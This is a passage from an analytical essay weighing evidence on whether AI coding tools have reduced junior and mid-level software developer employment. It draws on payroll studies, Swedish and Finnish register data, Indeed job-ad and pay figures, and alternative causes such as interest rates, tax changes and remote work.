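At firms that adopted AI because of a review, junior software hiring fell by about 45 percent. The interval runs from 1 to 85 percent, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to near collapse. "Junior" means the bottom two of Revelio's seven levels, where workers average about five years since finishing their education. Many of them would be too old for Brynjolfsson and colleagues' youngest group. "Senior" covers everyone from mid-level up, who average 9.5 years.

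The junior share of hires at these firms fell only in code-heavy roles, which suggests that Copilot replaces coding and that firms aren't turning away beginners in general. To test the two explanations, the researchers had a language model read a million job descriptions that workers had posted on LinkedIn before Copilot went on sale and estimate how much of each job was writing, testing and documenting code.

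They then put both explanations into one regression. For each standard deviation of extra coding, about the distance from a quality-assurance engineer to an application developer, hiring after a review fell by a further 3.7 percent. Being junior added only 1.2 percent to the fall. The coding result is borderline statistically significant. The junior result has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero, but it could also be a moderate penalty for being junior.

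These percentages look small because they average over every firm that had a review, and only about a fifth of those firms adopted as a result. Among that fifth, the effects would be about five times as large.

A last regression compares junior and senior hiring within each occupation. In an occupation with an average amount of coding, junior hiring fell by 2.5 percent relative to senior hiring, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. For each additional standard deviation of coding, relative junior hiring fell by a further 8.5 percent, a statistically significant decline. The ratio of junior to senior hires fell by about 13 percent in software engineering and did not change in systems and infrastructure.

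Seniority matters, but mainly in jobs that consist largely of coding. Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that juniors lost most in highly exposed occupations supports this. Premise 3 therefore holds best if it is limited to losses among juniors who mostly write code. A junior who looks after servers seems to have been fairly safe, at least while the tool was an assistant for writing programs. If this explanation is right, a senior developer who spends the day writing code from other people's designs is less protected than one would expect from the job title.

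Raymond and Dillon detected no change in separations, or in technical headcount after a year. But a fall in headcount could easily have been too small to detect across all the firms with a review. Firms in the sample hired about 2.5 percent of their staff each month in late 2022. If technical hiring ran at the same rate, an 8 percent cut in it would reduce technical staff by 0.2 percent a month, or about 2 percent over a year, and less if hiring slowed gradually. By the same arithmetic, the firms that adopted because of the review could have had up to a tenth fewer technical staff than they would otherwise have had.

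### Sweden and Finland

The American studies all rely on private data, and each sample is missing some workers. Sweden has records of all employees, because employers must tell the tax authority each month whom they have paid. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues linked these reports to population registers that give each person's age and occupation. They compared jobs with different AI exposure at the same employer, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do in the within-firm version of their test.

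In Sweden, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 5.5 percent (interval 4.9 to 5.8) by the first half of 2025, relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers. Workers aged 31 to 49 were essentially unaffected, and those over 50 gained slightly. The Swedish figure is close to the American within-firm estimates of about 5 to 7 percent, although the American data run a year longer and group occupations differently. Within the same employer, the effect on young workers therefore looks modest in both countries and far smaller than the 19 percent headline figure.

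The Swedish decline also came almost entirely from hiring, and the change in separations was only about a quarter as large. Swedish employment law generally requires employers making layoffs to start with the people they hired last, which makes it hard to keep new juniors while dismissing older staff. If employers had wanted to dismiss young people in exposed jobs, many of those young people would have been among the first to go under this rule.

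These figures are weak evidence about software developers, for whom Lodefalk and colleagues don't report a separate result. Women make up about 54 percent of the young Swedes in the most exposed jobs, mainly because so many work in payroll, administration and customer service. Software development, which is about 80 percent male, accounts for a smaller share of the group.

Evidence from Finland casts doubt on the idea that the loss of beginners' jobs follows directly from what AI can do. Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen used data on the whole Finnish population and a similar method, and found no comparable loss of beginners' jobs. To try to explain the difference, Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted their Swedish sample to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations and used the Finnish measure of exposure, but the Swedish decline barely changed. They suggest that Finnish firms may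 use AI less, hire differently, or draw on vocational training that leads young people into other kinds of work. There is no evidence yet for any of these explanations. If hiring practices or training turn out to be the reason, employers and governments can influence the losses.

### How far this is from a displaced majority

Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the payroll sample in November 2022. If their share among developers was similar, a 20 percent fall in the number of developers that age removed about 1.5 percent of developer jobs, or about 3 percent if their share was twice as high. The number of developers over about 35 has grown. This pattern looks most like the loss of beginners or the seniority-biased case in the first section's invented table, and nothing like the two-way split, in which sixty out of a hundred jobs disappear.

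Raymond and Dillon's results are consistent with a larger decline over a longer period. The firms in their sample were hiring 2.46 percent of their staff a month and losing 1.80 percent. If technical staff initially came and went at the same rates, every firm permanently cut its monthly hires by 36 percent, and people kept leaving at the old rate, staff numbers would fall and settle about an eighth below their starting level. Half of that decline would take a little over three years. With a 65 percent cut, the largest in the interval, staff numbers would settle about 52 percent lower. A displaced majority is therefore just within the range of the estimates, but only if all firms make the largest cut and nobody else hires the people they turn away. The number of developers has risen since 2022, so at least one of those conditions has not been met.

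The count should also include people who never got a developer job. Crane and Soto's estimate of 500,000 missing coder jobs gives a generous upper limit on their number. Even if all of those jobs had been for developers, and each would have gone to a different person who is now shut out, these people would make up about a sixth of a group that also includes Bessen's 2.5 million working developers, or just under a quarter using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' smaller count.

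The broad statistics show little sign of mass displacement. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) notes that the United States had more software developers per capita in 2025 than in 2021. Averages like this can hide worse prospects for beginners, so recent graduates are a better test. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the monthly household survey to look for a jump in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. It found none compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who say they want a job but aren't looking for one adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either.

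Figures for all graduates, however, mostly cover people who never meant to write software. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by subject. It finds that initial employment was about 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower for those from the subjects most exposed to AI, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Graduates who take lower-paid work in another sector don't count as unemployed, which may be why the two studies seem to disagree.

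This evidence reveals little about the middle of the profession, where Herrengt and others expect the damage. The payroll data come closest, and they show growth among developers in their late thirties and forties. But a 38-year-old developer may be mid-level or senior, and the two studies that use job titles don't isolate mid-level developers. Raymond and Dillon count them as senior, and Hosseini and Lichtinger compare only juniors with seniors. If firms were replacing mid-level developers with senior ones of the same age, none of the three studies would show it.

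## Job advertisements, pay, and explanations other than AI

Head counts by age can miss a loss of mid-level developers, but job advertisements should show it, because employers usually state the experience they want. Advertisements also help test premise 4, that AI is the cause, because records of them go back well before ChatGPT.

### Who employers advertise for

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported in July 2026 that 69.3 percent of American software advertisements in the first quarter were for senior jobs, about 26 percent for mid-level ones, and 4.5 percent for entry-level ones. Across all occupations, 14 percent of advertisements are for senior jobs and 46 percent for entry-level ones.

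AI can't have caused most of this imbalance. Between 2019 and 2025 the senior share of technology job advertisements rose by 9 percentage points. If the senior share in software rose by the same amount, about 60 percent of software advertisements were already senior in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Over the same period the mid-level share of technology advertisements fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share by just over one point. But the entry-level share was small to begin with, so on the same rough calculation it fell by about a fifth, compared with a little under a quarter for the mid-level share.

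These shares peak at the senior end and get smaller at each step down. That counts against the barbell version of the forecast, in which mid-level jobs shrink and a large group of badly paid juniors remains. In the two-way split, the second large group is displaced developers, whom job advertisements can't show because they are outside the occupation.

Indeed has recently changed how it sorts advertisements, so older figures are not comparable with newer ones. For an analysis with data to mid-2025, Indeed Hiring Lab counted a technology job as senior if its title included a word such as "senior", "lead", "principal" or "manager", and separately grouped advertisements by the years of experience they asked for. Indeed now uses an algorithm to classify each advertisement by the responsibilities and training it describes. Entry-level jobs need little experience, typically up to a year. Mid-level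 jobs cover day-to-day work and typically need two to four years. Senior jobs involve setting strategy or advanced specialist knowledge and typically need five years or more. The algorithm adjusts for what each occupation normally requires, so asking for a bachelor's degree doesn't move a software job up a level. In a manually checked sample, about 95 percent of the labels were correct.

Under the older method, 42 percent of technology advertisements in the second quarter of 2025 asked for at least five years of experience, while the newer method classes 69 percent of software advertisements as senior. The difference is not a trend, because the older figure covers a wider group of jobs, including IT support, and leaves out advertisements that mention no experience requirement.

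A drawback of the new method is that its algorithm may relabel a junior advertisement as mid-level or senior if the employer rewrites it to ask for more advanced skills, even when the same sort of person gets the job. Employers do seem to be asking for more. Zillman (2026), in *How AI and ‘experience creep’ are making it harder for new graduates*, describes technology firms wanting fuller résumés for entry-level posts. Wang and colleagues found that the average AI exposure of advertised jobs fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. For the period from the third quarter of 2023 onward, they attribute 52 percent of the decline to firms advertising different jobs, 39 percent to firms changing the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest to the two together.

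The older figures still allow a rough estimate of how many advertisements each group lost. Technology advertisements on Indeed fell by over half in the three years to May 2025. The table is based on a fall of exactly half, from 100 to 50, and on the assumption that advertisements with no stated requirement followed the same pattern as the rest.

| Experience asked for | Second quarter 2022 | Second quarter 2025 | Change |
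|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 17 | 9 | −47% |
| 2 to 4 years | 46 | 20 | −57% |
| 5 years or more | 37 | 21 | −43% |
| All | 100 | 50 | −50% |

Every experience group lost heavily, and people with two to four years' experience did worst. This is much closer to a uniform fall than to a split. The pattern by job title is similar. In February 2025, advertisements for senior and managerial jobs were 19 percent below their level five years earlier and other advertisements were 34 percent below, but that gap opened during the boom that ended in 2022. Afterwards, both kinds fell by similar proportions.

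In April 2026, advertisements for IT jobs as a whole were still 30 percent below their pre-pandemic level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Snapshot* (2026). Advertisements for all jobs were 2.4 percent above their pre-pandemic level, according to its *US Labor Market Trends* (2026).

Job advertisements at different levels of seniority mostly moved together during the fall, but in the recovery a clear gap has opened between senior posts and all the others. Between January 2025 and May 2026, senior advertisements across all occupations rose 13.5 percent, while mid-level ones fell 6.7 percent and entry-level ones 6.3 percent. Indeed Hiring Lab attributes the senior rise mainly to technology, engineering and other professional services. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing* that Svenja Gudell, Indeed's chief economist,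 believes industries such as software development are adding jobs. Part of that growth is in AI, since software advertisements linked to AI rose 14 percent in the year to April.

### What employers offer to pay

Indeed published Jack Kennedy's analysis of advertised salaries on 17 September 2026, and Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026) reports its main results. Advertised pay had risen about 46 percent since the start of 2021 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development. It rose 41 percent in moderately exposed occupations and 25 percent in the least exposed, such as nursing and food service. The gap opened around 2024.

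Some of the rise in advertised pay reflects a change in which jobs employers advertise. In the most exposed occupations, entry-level posts fell from 29 to 10 percent of advertisements, while senior posts rose from 22 to 47 percent (see the first section). If entry-level jobs paid $60,000, mid-level jobs $90,000 and senior jobs $140,000 (invented figures), and these salaries stayed the same, this shift alone would raise the average advertised salary from $92,300 to $110,500, or about 20 percent.

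Kennedy allowed for such shifts in three models, each estimating how much faster pay grew in exposed occupations after ChatGPT than it otherwise would have. Four-Leaf's *Is AI pushing pay down?* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells interview coaching, reports the results. The estimate is 5.7 percent with the mix of occupations held constant, and 4.7 percent when the same job titles are compared over time. With the share of senior posts in each occupation held constant, it falls to 2.4 percent, which could be due to chance. Indeed warns that this last model may correct too much. If AI is one reason employers now want more senior people, holding seniority constant removes part of AI's effect.

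Duprey concludes that most of the premium is a reward for "experience directing AI systems", but the models show only that employers advertise a larger share of senior posts. Those posts paid more than junior ones long before developers began directing AI systems.

Pay within each level is more direct evidence of whether earnings are splitting. Advertised pay for senior posts in exposed occupations has risen 45 percent since 2021, compared with 28 percent for senior posts elsewhere. At entry level the gap is only about 2 points. That suggests AI has favoured seniors, but when pay is measured from 2022, the gap is much more even across levels, at about 5 points for entry-level posts. Kennedy calls the differences between levels suggestive, because most of them aren't statistically significant. From either starting date, entry-level pay in exposed jobs has at least kept up with entry-level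 pay elsewhere, so the beginners whom employers still want are not falling into a separate, badly paid tier.

Hourly workers may be doing worse than salaried ones. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that advertised salaries rose 2.9 percent between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while advertised hourly pay rose 1.7 percent. HR Dive, covering the same analysis, reports that hourly pay fell in software development. Entry-level workers in general are more likely to be paid by the hour, so a study of salaries alone may leave out some of the weakest junior jobs.

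An analysis of what workers earn, rather than what employers offer, points the other way. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reports that Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management found that pay after inflation grew 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones after 2023. They found no significant effect on the number of jobs. The evidence is thin, because the study includes 321 of about 800 occupations and only 11 of these count as highly exposed, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese report of CNBC's coverage. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, also points out that if AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings on other workers, whose pay then rises. Developers would then seem to be falling behind even if their own pay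 had not suffered.

Both sets of figures could be right, since a firm can offer high salaries to attract a few senior recruits while giving its existing staff smaller raises. Payroll records suggest that neither effect has been large so far. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that firms have mainly adjusted headcount rather than pay.

### Whether the fall began before ChatGPT

Employers increasingly attribute their job cuts to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, counted 116,175 announced American cuts in the first eight months of 2026 for which the employer cited AI, Tech Times UK reports. That was about 22 percent of all announced cuts, and more than double the 54,836 attributed to AI in all of 2025. These statements are poor evidence of cause, because an executive would rather tell investors that the company is adopting AI than that it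 hired too many people. The figures also cover layoffs, whereas the payroll studies found that young workers are losing out because firms don't hire them.

Timing is a better test. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, examines advertisements collected from company sites and job boards between 2018 and 2025. It scores each occupation's exposure to AI from 0 to 1, using Anthropic's data on which tasks AI could do, which ones people use it for, and whether people hand over those tasks or ask for help with them. It counts occupations scoring at least 0.2 as highly exposed.

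For each quarter, the researchers estimated how far advertisements in highly exposed occupations had moved relative to those in other occupations, compared with the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. If AI caused the fall, the gap between the two groups should be constant until then and widen afterwards. Advertisements in exposed occupations did fall relative to the rest, but the fall began before 2022, with no clear change of direction after ChatGPT appeared. The gap also stopped growing after 2023, while AI tools were improving and spreading.

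The New York Fed researchers then compared junior with senior advertisements within the highly exposed occupations. If AI were replacing beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen faster, but the difference between the two fluctuated without a trend. The researchers conclude that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is not its main cause. In the bank's surveys of local firms, many more reported retraining staff in exposed jobs than cutting back on hiring.

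Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet (2026) make a similar argument. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, falls in entry-level hiring may be due to wider economic forces instead of AI taking over the work. Curto Millet is chief economist at Google, which sells AI, though the New York Fed independently reached much the same view.

This is strong evidence that AI didn't start the decline in advertisements, but much weaker evidence that AI has had no effect since. Like Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison of firms, the method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. These groups were already drifting apart, so the comparison could miss a real effect as easily as show a false one. For example, if high interest rates pushed down advertisements for developers in 2022 and their effect then faded, advertisements should have recovered. If AI then kept them down, the gap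 would have stayed the same, as it did.

The study also covers every highly exposed occupation, so it contains nothing specific to software, and because it ends in 2025, it contains little about coding agents. It has only two levels of seniority, which could hide losses among mid-level staff.

Evidence from other sources is mixed. *Canaries in the column?* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, finds that the more exposed a British occupation was to AI, the more its online vacancies fell. Its exposure measure combines several indices and was checked against surveys of which firms use AI. But this comparison across occupations doesn't show when vacancies began to fall, and interest rates rose in Britain too.

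In Indeed's older analysis, technology advertisements were already falling by mid-2022, but their experience requirements did not begin rising until early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Requirements rose only in technology; elsewhere, the share of advertisements requiring at least five years of experience fell from 16 to 11 percent between 2022 and 2025. Indeed considers AI a possible reason for the higher requirements, but requirements eased in marketing, human resources and administrative work, where current AI tools can also do many of the tasks. AI may have affected technology first because firms there adopted it earlier, but in early 2023 hardly any firm had used a coding assistant for long.

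Wang and colleagues, who used a sample from the same advertising database as the New York Fed, found that firms changed their senior advertisements earlier than their junior ones. About 71 percent of the change in senior advertisements came from firms advertising a different mix of jobs. If AI was responsible, firms did not simply start with junior jobs and move up to senior ones.

### Why advertisements and payrolls disagree

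The New York Fed finds no difference between juniors and seniors, while payroll records show employment falling among young workers and rising among older ones. Both can be correct, because an equal cut in hiring still affects young and older employment very differently.

A hypothetical firm has 40 developers aged 22 to 25 and 300 older ones. Each year it hires ten people aged 22 and 20 older people. Nobody under 26 leaves, ten people turn 26, and a tenth of the older group leaves, so the firm stays the same size. If it cuts hiring by 30 percent at every age, after four years it will have 28 young developers, a fall of 30 percent, and about 279 older ones, a fall of 7 percent. The young group shrinks more because it consists entirely of people hired in the past four years, while the older group includes people hired over decades.

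Higher interest rates could therefore explain much of the pattern in the payroll data, even if no firm preferred experienced developers, but they can't explain all of it. The older group shrinks in the example, whereas the number of older developers has grown. A uniform cut in hiring would also leave the junior share of new hires unchanged, but Raymond and Dillon found that this share fell in code-heavy jobs at firms that adopted Copilot.

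Advertisements also measure junior hiring badly. Indeed's figures count the advertisements open on an average day, so one that stays up for 90 days counts three times as much as one that stays up for 30. If a firm recruits ten seniors and ten juniors, and the senior posts take three times as long to fill, 75 percent of its open advertisements will be senior. Senior posts probably take longer to fill when every junior post attracts a large number of applicants. This may explain part of the 69 percent figure.

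An entry-level advertisement may not lead to a young hire. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that in May 2026 close to half of all applications from people with ten or more years' experience were for entry-level jobs, and only 12 percent were for senior ones. These figures cover all occupations and may be different for developers. If employers advertised the same number of junior posts but filled more of them with 35-year-olds, payroll records would show a loss of young workers that advertisements by seniority would not.

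Some advertisements lead to no hire. Ascott (2026), in *We Went To Indeed FutureWorks*, describes a growing problem of "ghost jobs", which employers advertise without really trying to fill. Advertisements can also undercount hires, because large employers often take on graduates through internships and university recruitment, where one advertisement can cover dozens of places or none is needed. Payrolls are a better record of who has lost work, but advertisements are more useful for dating a change in what employers want.

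### Causes other than AI

An explanation other than AI has to account for both the collapse in technology job advertisements from 2022 and the shift towards senior people, which is clearest in work that consists mostly of coding. Most of these explanations account for the collapse better than the shift.

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to over 5 percent by mid-2023. Firms pay developers now to build things that earn money later, so interest rates affect the hiring of developers more than the hiring of waiters. If a program costs $1 million to build today and brings in $1.3 million in five years, that revenue is worth $1.24 million today at an interest rate of 1 percent a year, but only $0.97 million at 6 percent. At the higher rate the program loses money, so the firm doesn't hire anyone to build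 it. The effect is strongest for start-ups that rely on investors' money.

The timing of the interest rate rises fits the collapse in job advertisements well. It fits later events less well, because the Fed started cutting rates in September 2024 and the gap for young workers kept growing. Rates may still be high enough to hold back some projects, and Hiring Lab (2026) noted that by June, investors had almost given up on further cuts that year. But senior advertisements recovered even though they faced the same rates as junior ones. If high rates make projects unprofitable, both groups should lose work, unless firms cut new posts first. Adjusting for rates also barely changes the payroll results, and Hosseini and Lichtinger saw no sign that juniors at AI-adopting firms were unusually sensitive to monetary policy.

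**Pandemic over-hiring.** Fenton's account of a hiring boom and a correction overlaps with the interest-rate explanation, because cheap borrowing financed the boom. The correction can push hiring well below normal. If a firm needs 100 developers, has 120, and loses 20 a year, it can return to the right size by hiring nobody for a year. A hiring freeze hurts beginners most, even when the firm has no preference against them, because they don't yet have jobs.

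A freeze of that kind should end when the surplus is gone. Four years after the peak, which is a long time to absorb a surplus, IT advertisements were still 30 percent below their pre-pandemic level, and the total number of American developers had grown in the meantime. Over-hiring explains a good part of the early fall. In the payroll data, about 13 of the 30 points that young workers in exposed jobs lost after 2020 only reversed an earlier gain. It is harder to separate the rest from the effects of AI. The CNBC coverage that 凤凰网 reported makes the same point about pay, since a correction after a boom would hold down wages as well as jobs.

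**Tax.** Until 2022 an American firm could deduct the whole cost of developing software from its income in the year it spent the money. Starting with tax years that began in 2022, a 2017 law made firms spread the deduction over five years, or 15 years for work done abroad. In the first year they could deduct a tenth of the cost of domestic work. A start-up that spent all of its $1 million in sales on American developers made no profit but owed 21 percent tax on $900,000, or $189,000. Some small firms would have had to cut staff to pay the tax.

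The timing of the US tax rule that ended the immediate deduction for software development is again about right, and the rule affected software more than most office work. But it raised the cost of senior and junior developers by the same proportion, so it doesn't explain a shift toward senior developers. It also can't explain why British vacancies fell in occupations exposed to AI or why young Swedes in exposed jobs lost ground. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025. If the tax had been holding back junior hiring in particular, entry-level advertisements should have picked up over the following year, but in May 2026 they were still 6 percent below their January 2025 level.

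**Remote work.** Indeed Hiring Lab notes that researchers at the New York Fed have linked recent graduates' difficulties more closely to remote work than to AI. This is probably because beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, and managers can't easily supervise or train someone who is always at home. Firms that went remote would then prefer people who already know the job. Unlike the tax and interest-rate explanations, this one predicts a lasting preference for experience. Its effects are also hard to separate from those of AI, because the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with, especially software development.

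Three facts count against remote work as the main cause. Remote work spread in 2020, but firms hired young developers eagerly for the next two years. People can also look after servers and networks from home, yet Raymond and Dillon found no fall in hiring for that work when firms adopted Copilot. The payroll researchers found that adjusting for remote work made little difference. Remote work may still have made firms more willing to stop training beginners once AI offered an alternative.

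**Offshoring.** Once a team works remotely, a colleague in another country may be nearly as convenient as one across town, and is usually cheaper. American payroll data don't include jobs abroad, so a job that moved overseas would look like one that nobody filled. Offshoring and AI also tend to take over the same tasks, those that someone can specify clearly, hand over and check. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers fared worst in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, but the tasks in those occupations may be easy to hand to anyone, including workers abroad.

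That makes offshoring the rival explanation that would be hardest to distinguish from AI in the payroll studies. The best evidence against it is again the Copilot study, where the date of a contract review determined which firms adopted the tool first. There is no reason those dates should match decisions to move work abroad. The tax rule also discourages offshoring, because since 2022 firms have had to deduct the cost of foreign development over 15 years, and the 2025 change left that in place. Neither point shows how many junior jobs went overseas. Tracking the same firms' hiring in every country where they operate could settle much of that question.

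American universities awarded roughly 110,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2023, about twice as many as ten years earlier. Many of these students chose the subject when developers were scarce and well paid, then graduated into a slump. The larger supply of graduates explains why each advertisement attracts more applicants and why graduates find the job search harder than their predecessors did a few years earlier.

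A growing supply of graduates doesn't explain why fewer young developers have jobs. When more people offer the same work and employers want as much of it as before, pay should fall and employment should rise. Instead, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20 percent in the payroll data, and base pay across the economy changed little. Explaining those figures requires a fall in demand. The supply of graduates mainly affects how many people that fall leaves without a job.

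These causes can also combine with AI. A firm may have frozen junior hiring in 2022 because borrowing was expensive, then left those jobs unfilled in 2024, when it could afford to hire again, because its seniors were managing with AI. A researcher who looked only at when junior hiring began to fall would conclude that AI was not a cause, even though without AI the firm would have hired juniors again.

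The recovery is therefore a better test of these explanations than the fall. If interest rates, over-hiring and tax fully explained the fall, junior advertisements should return along with senior ones as those pressures ease. So far only senior advertisements have grown. But sixteen months is a short record, and firms often rehire experienced people first after a slump because they are useful sooner. If entry-level advertisements are still falling after another year or two of senior growth, it will be hard to attribute the difference to the order in which firms rehire.

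## What happens to those who leave or never get in

The fall in junior hiring, whatever its cause, creates a second peak only if the people it harms stay out of the occupation (premise 5). This premise is the hardest to test because many of these people have never held a developer job, and no official data series tracks them.

### Five routes and the records that cover them

People can end up outside the occupation in five ways, and different records cover each.

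| Route | Where it shows up | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Never hired | Employers' hiring counts, payroll head counts by age | Who the person was and what they did instead |
| Laid off | Layoff announcements, household surveys | How many were developers, and whether firms made all the cuts they announced |
| Resigned | Total separations, LinkedIn histories | Whether the employer pushed them to go |
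| Retired | Household surveys, as people outside the labour force | Whether they would have stayed in a better market |
| Changed occupation | Household surveys that interview people repeatedly, LinkedIn histories | Moves that people never post, and jobs that changed only in title |

Studies usually report separations as a single total, which can hide a rise in layoffs. For example, 1.5 percent of a firm's developers might resign each month while it lays off 0.3 percent. If the market worsens and developers become afraid to leave, resignations might fall to 1.0 percent while layoffs rise to 0.8 percent. Separations are 1.8 percent in both cases. Something like this may have happened to young graduates. The College Fix reports that the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, found that their layoff rates had nearly doubled from pre-pandemic levels. That figure covers all graduates,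 not just developers, but it shows that Raymond and Dillon's finding of no change in separations doesn't rule out more layoffs.

Firms can also shrink without dismissing anyone or formally freezing hiring. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes "non-backfilling", in which an employer does not replace workers who leave. Each departure then makes the group of young workers slightly smaller.

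### Why there are few unemployed developers to count

As Atkinson and Yamco explain in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, the American household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who loses a café job and then applies only for programming jobs is counted as an unemployed café worker.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that firms which used to hire 100 graduates a year as developers now hire 64. Of the other 36, 15 might take different office jobs, 6 go back to university, 9 keep the shop jobs they had as students and 6 have no work. However the 36 are divided, the count of unemployed developers doesn't rise, because none of them became developers.

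Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas got round this by tracking how people moved into and out of work from month to month. The share of 20- to 24-year-olds working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. Young people in those jobs were no more likely than before to become unemployed. But among young people just entering the labour force, the share who went straight into a highly exposed job had dropped by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023. People of this age make up only about 9 percent of the labour force, so the whole decline could have added at most 0.1 percentage points to national unemployment.

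An Anthropic study found a similar fall, of about 14 percent compared with 2022, in the rate at which young people start jobs exposed to AI, according to TechInformed. The result is barely statistically significant. The researchers also note that those not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or returned to education.

The largest estimate of jobs that never appeared comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so over half of the shortfall is growth that didn't happen. The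 researchers name AI as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The estimate also depends on the trend line, and there is no particular reason office work should have kept growing at its old pace.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* agrees that the problem is weak hiring but doubts that AI is the cause, because hiring is slow in every industry. It adds that the information sector, which many people consider highly exposed to AI, employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates. That is a good argument against blaming AI for graduates' troubles in general, but not against blaming it for the troubles of would-be developers.

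### Computer science graduates

The New York Fed estimates that about 5.7 percent of recent graduates, those aged 22 to 27, were unemployed in the first quarter of 2026. Their underemployment rate, which counts those in jobs that don't usually require a degree, was 41.5 percent. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, notes that recent graduates' unemployment rate was typically below the national rate in the 1990s and early 2000s but is now well above it.

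Computer science graduates have higher unemployment than the average graduate. In the bank's breakdown by subject, which uses 2024 census data, 7.0 percent were unemployed, the fifth-highest rate of 73 subjects (Ngo, 2026, *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*). The rate for computer engineering was 7.8 percent. An earlier edition gave rates of 6.1 percent for computer science and 7.5 percent for computer engineering, which the think tank EIG disputed in *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*.

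Unemployment alone gives a misleading picture here. In that earlier edition, computer science graduates were somewhat more likely than other graduates to be unemployed, but much less likely to be underemployed, meaning in a job that didn't need their degree. Only 16.5 percent were underemployed, one of the lowest rates for any subject. They may be holding out for software jobs, or they may find other graduate work fairly easily. A computer science graduate who becomes a bank analyst has left software, but counts as employed and not underemployed in these figures.

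Evidence on how long they search is also mixed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that 2023 and 2024 graduates whose first job was highly exposed to AI had searched longer than their classmates. But when the researchers counted only first jobs that began within a year of graduation, to give every class the same time to find one, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had found work faster than their peers, by about as much as in 2017–2019. For the class of 2024, over a six-month window, there was no significant difference. All of these comparisons leave out people who haven't found a first job, the group premise 5 is about.

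New York Fed researchers attribute 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among graduates under 29 to remote work, The Daily Upside reports. The rate rose from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025, which leaves about 0.2 percentage points for all other causes, including AI.

Students have responded to the poor market by turning away from computing. In a Computing Research Association survey in autumn 2025, 62 percent of the university computing programmes that replied had fewer undergraduates than a year earlier. The decline does not help people already looking for work, because most students who started that autumn will not graduate until 2029.

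### Layoffs and what employers blame

American employers announced about 1.2 million job cuts in 2025, about 154,000 of them in technology, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. They attributed about 5 percent of all cuts to AI that year and 22 percent in the first eight months of 2026. The share may have risen because AI improved or because more employers used it as an excuse.

Some employers admit that their layoffs are partly due to over-hiring during the pandemic. The payments company Block grew from 3,900 staff to 12,500 between 2020 and 2022 and later announced that it would lay off nearly half of its workforce (Richter, 2026, *The US Labor Market Confounds with its Countercurrents*). Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, conceded, "yes we over-hired during covid".

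Layoffs are also a poor guide to how many developers a firm employs, because many firms lay off some people while hiring others. *Where AI-Displaced Engineers Actually Go* (Freeman, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells software to engineering teams, puts technology layoffs between 2022 and 2024 at more than 400,000. Yet Meta has 19 percent more engineers than in January 2022, Google 16 percent more and Apple 13 percent more.

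### Where they go next

Freeman also summarises two sources on people who lost technology jobs. The training company 365 Data Science traced 1,157 workers who lost their jobs between November 2022 and January 2023. By March 2023 about 40 percent had found new jobs, mostly in technology, and 19 percent of those with new jobs had joined smaller software firms. According to Karat, which runs technical interviews for employers, 61 percent of displaced developers aimed for a job at their old level, 27 percent moved up a level by going to smaller organisations, and 12 percent interviewed for more junior jobs.

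This suggests that experienced developers who lose a job usually stay in the field, which counts against premise 5, but the evidence is thin. Sixty percent of the 365 Data Science group had not found a job when the study ended, a few months after the layoffs at most, and the group included recruiters and marketing staff as well as developers. Karat's figures partly describe the jobs people applied for, not necessarily the ones they got. Both sources also predate coding agents.

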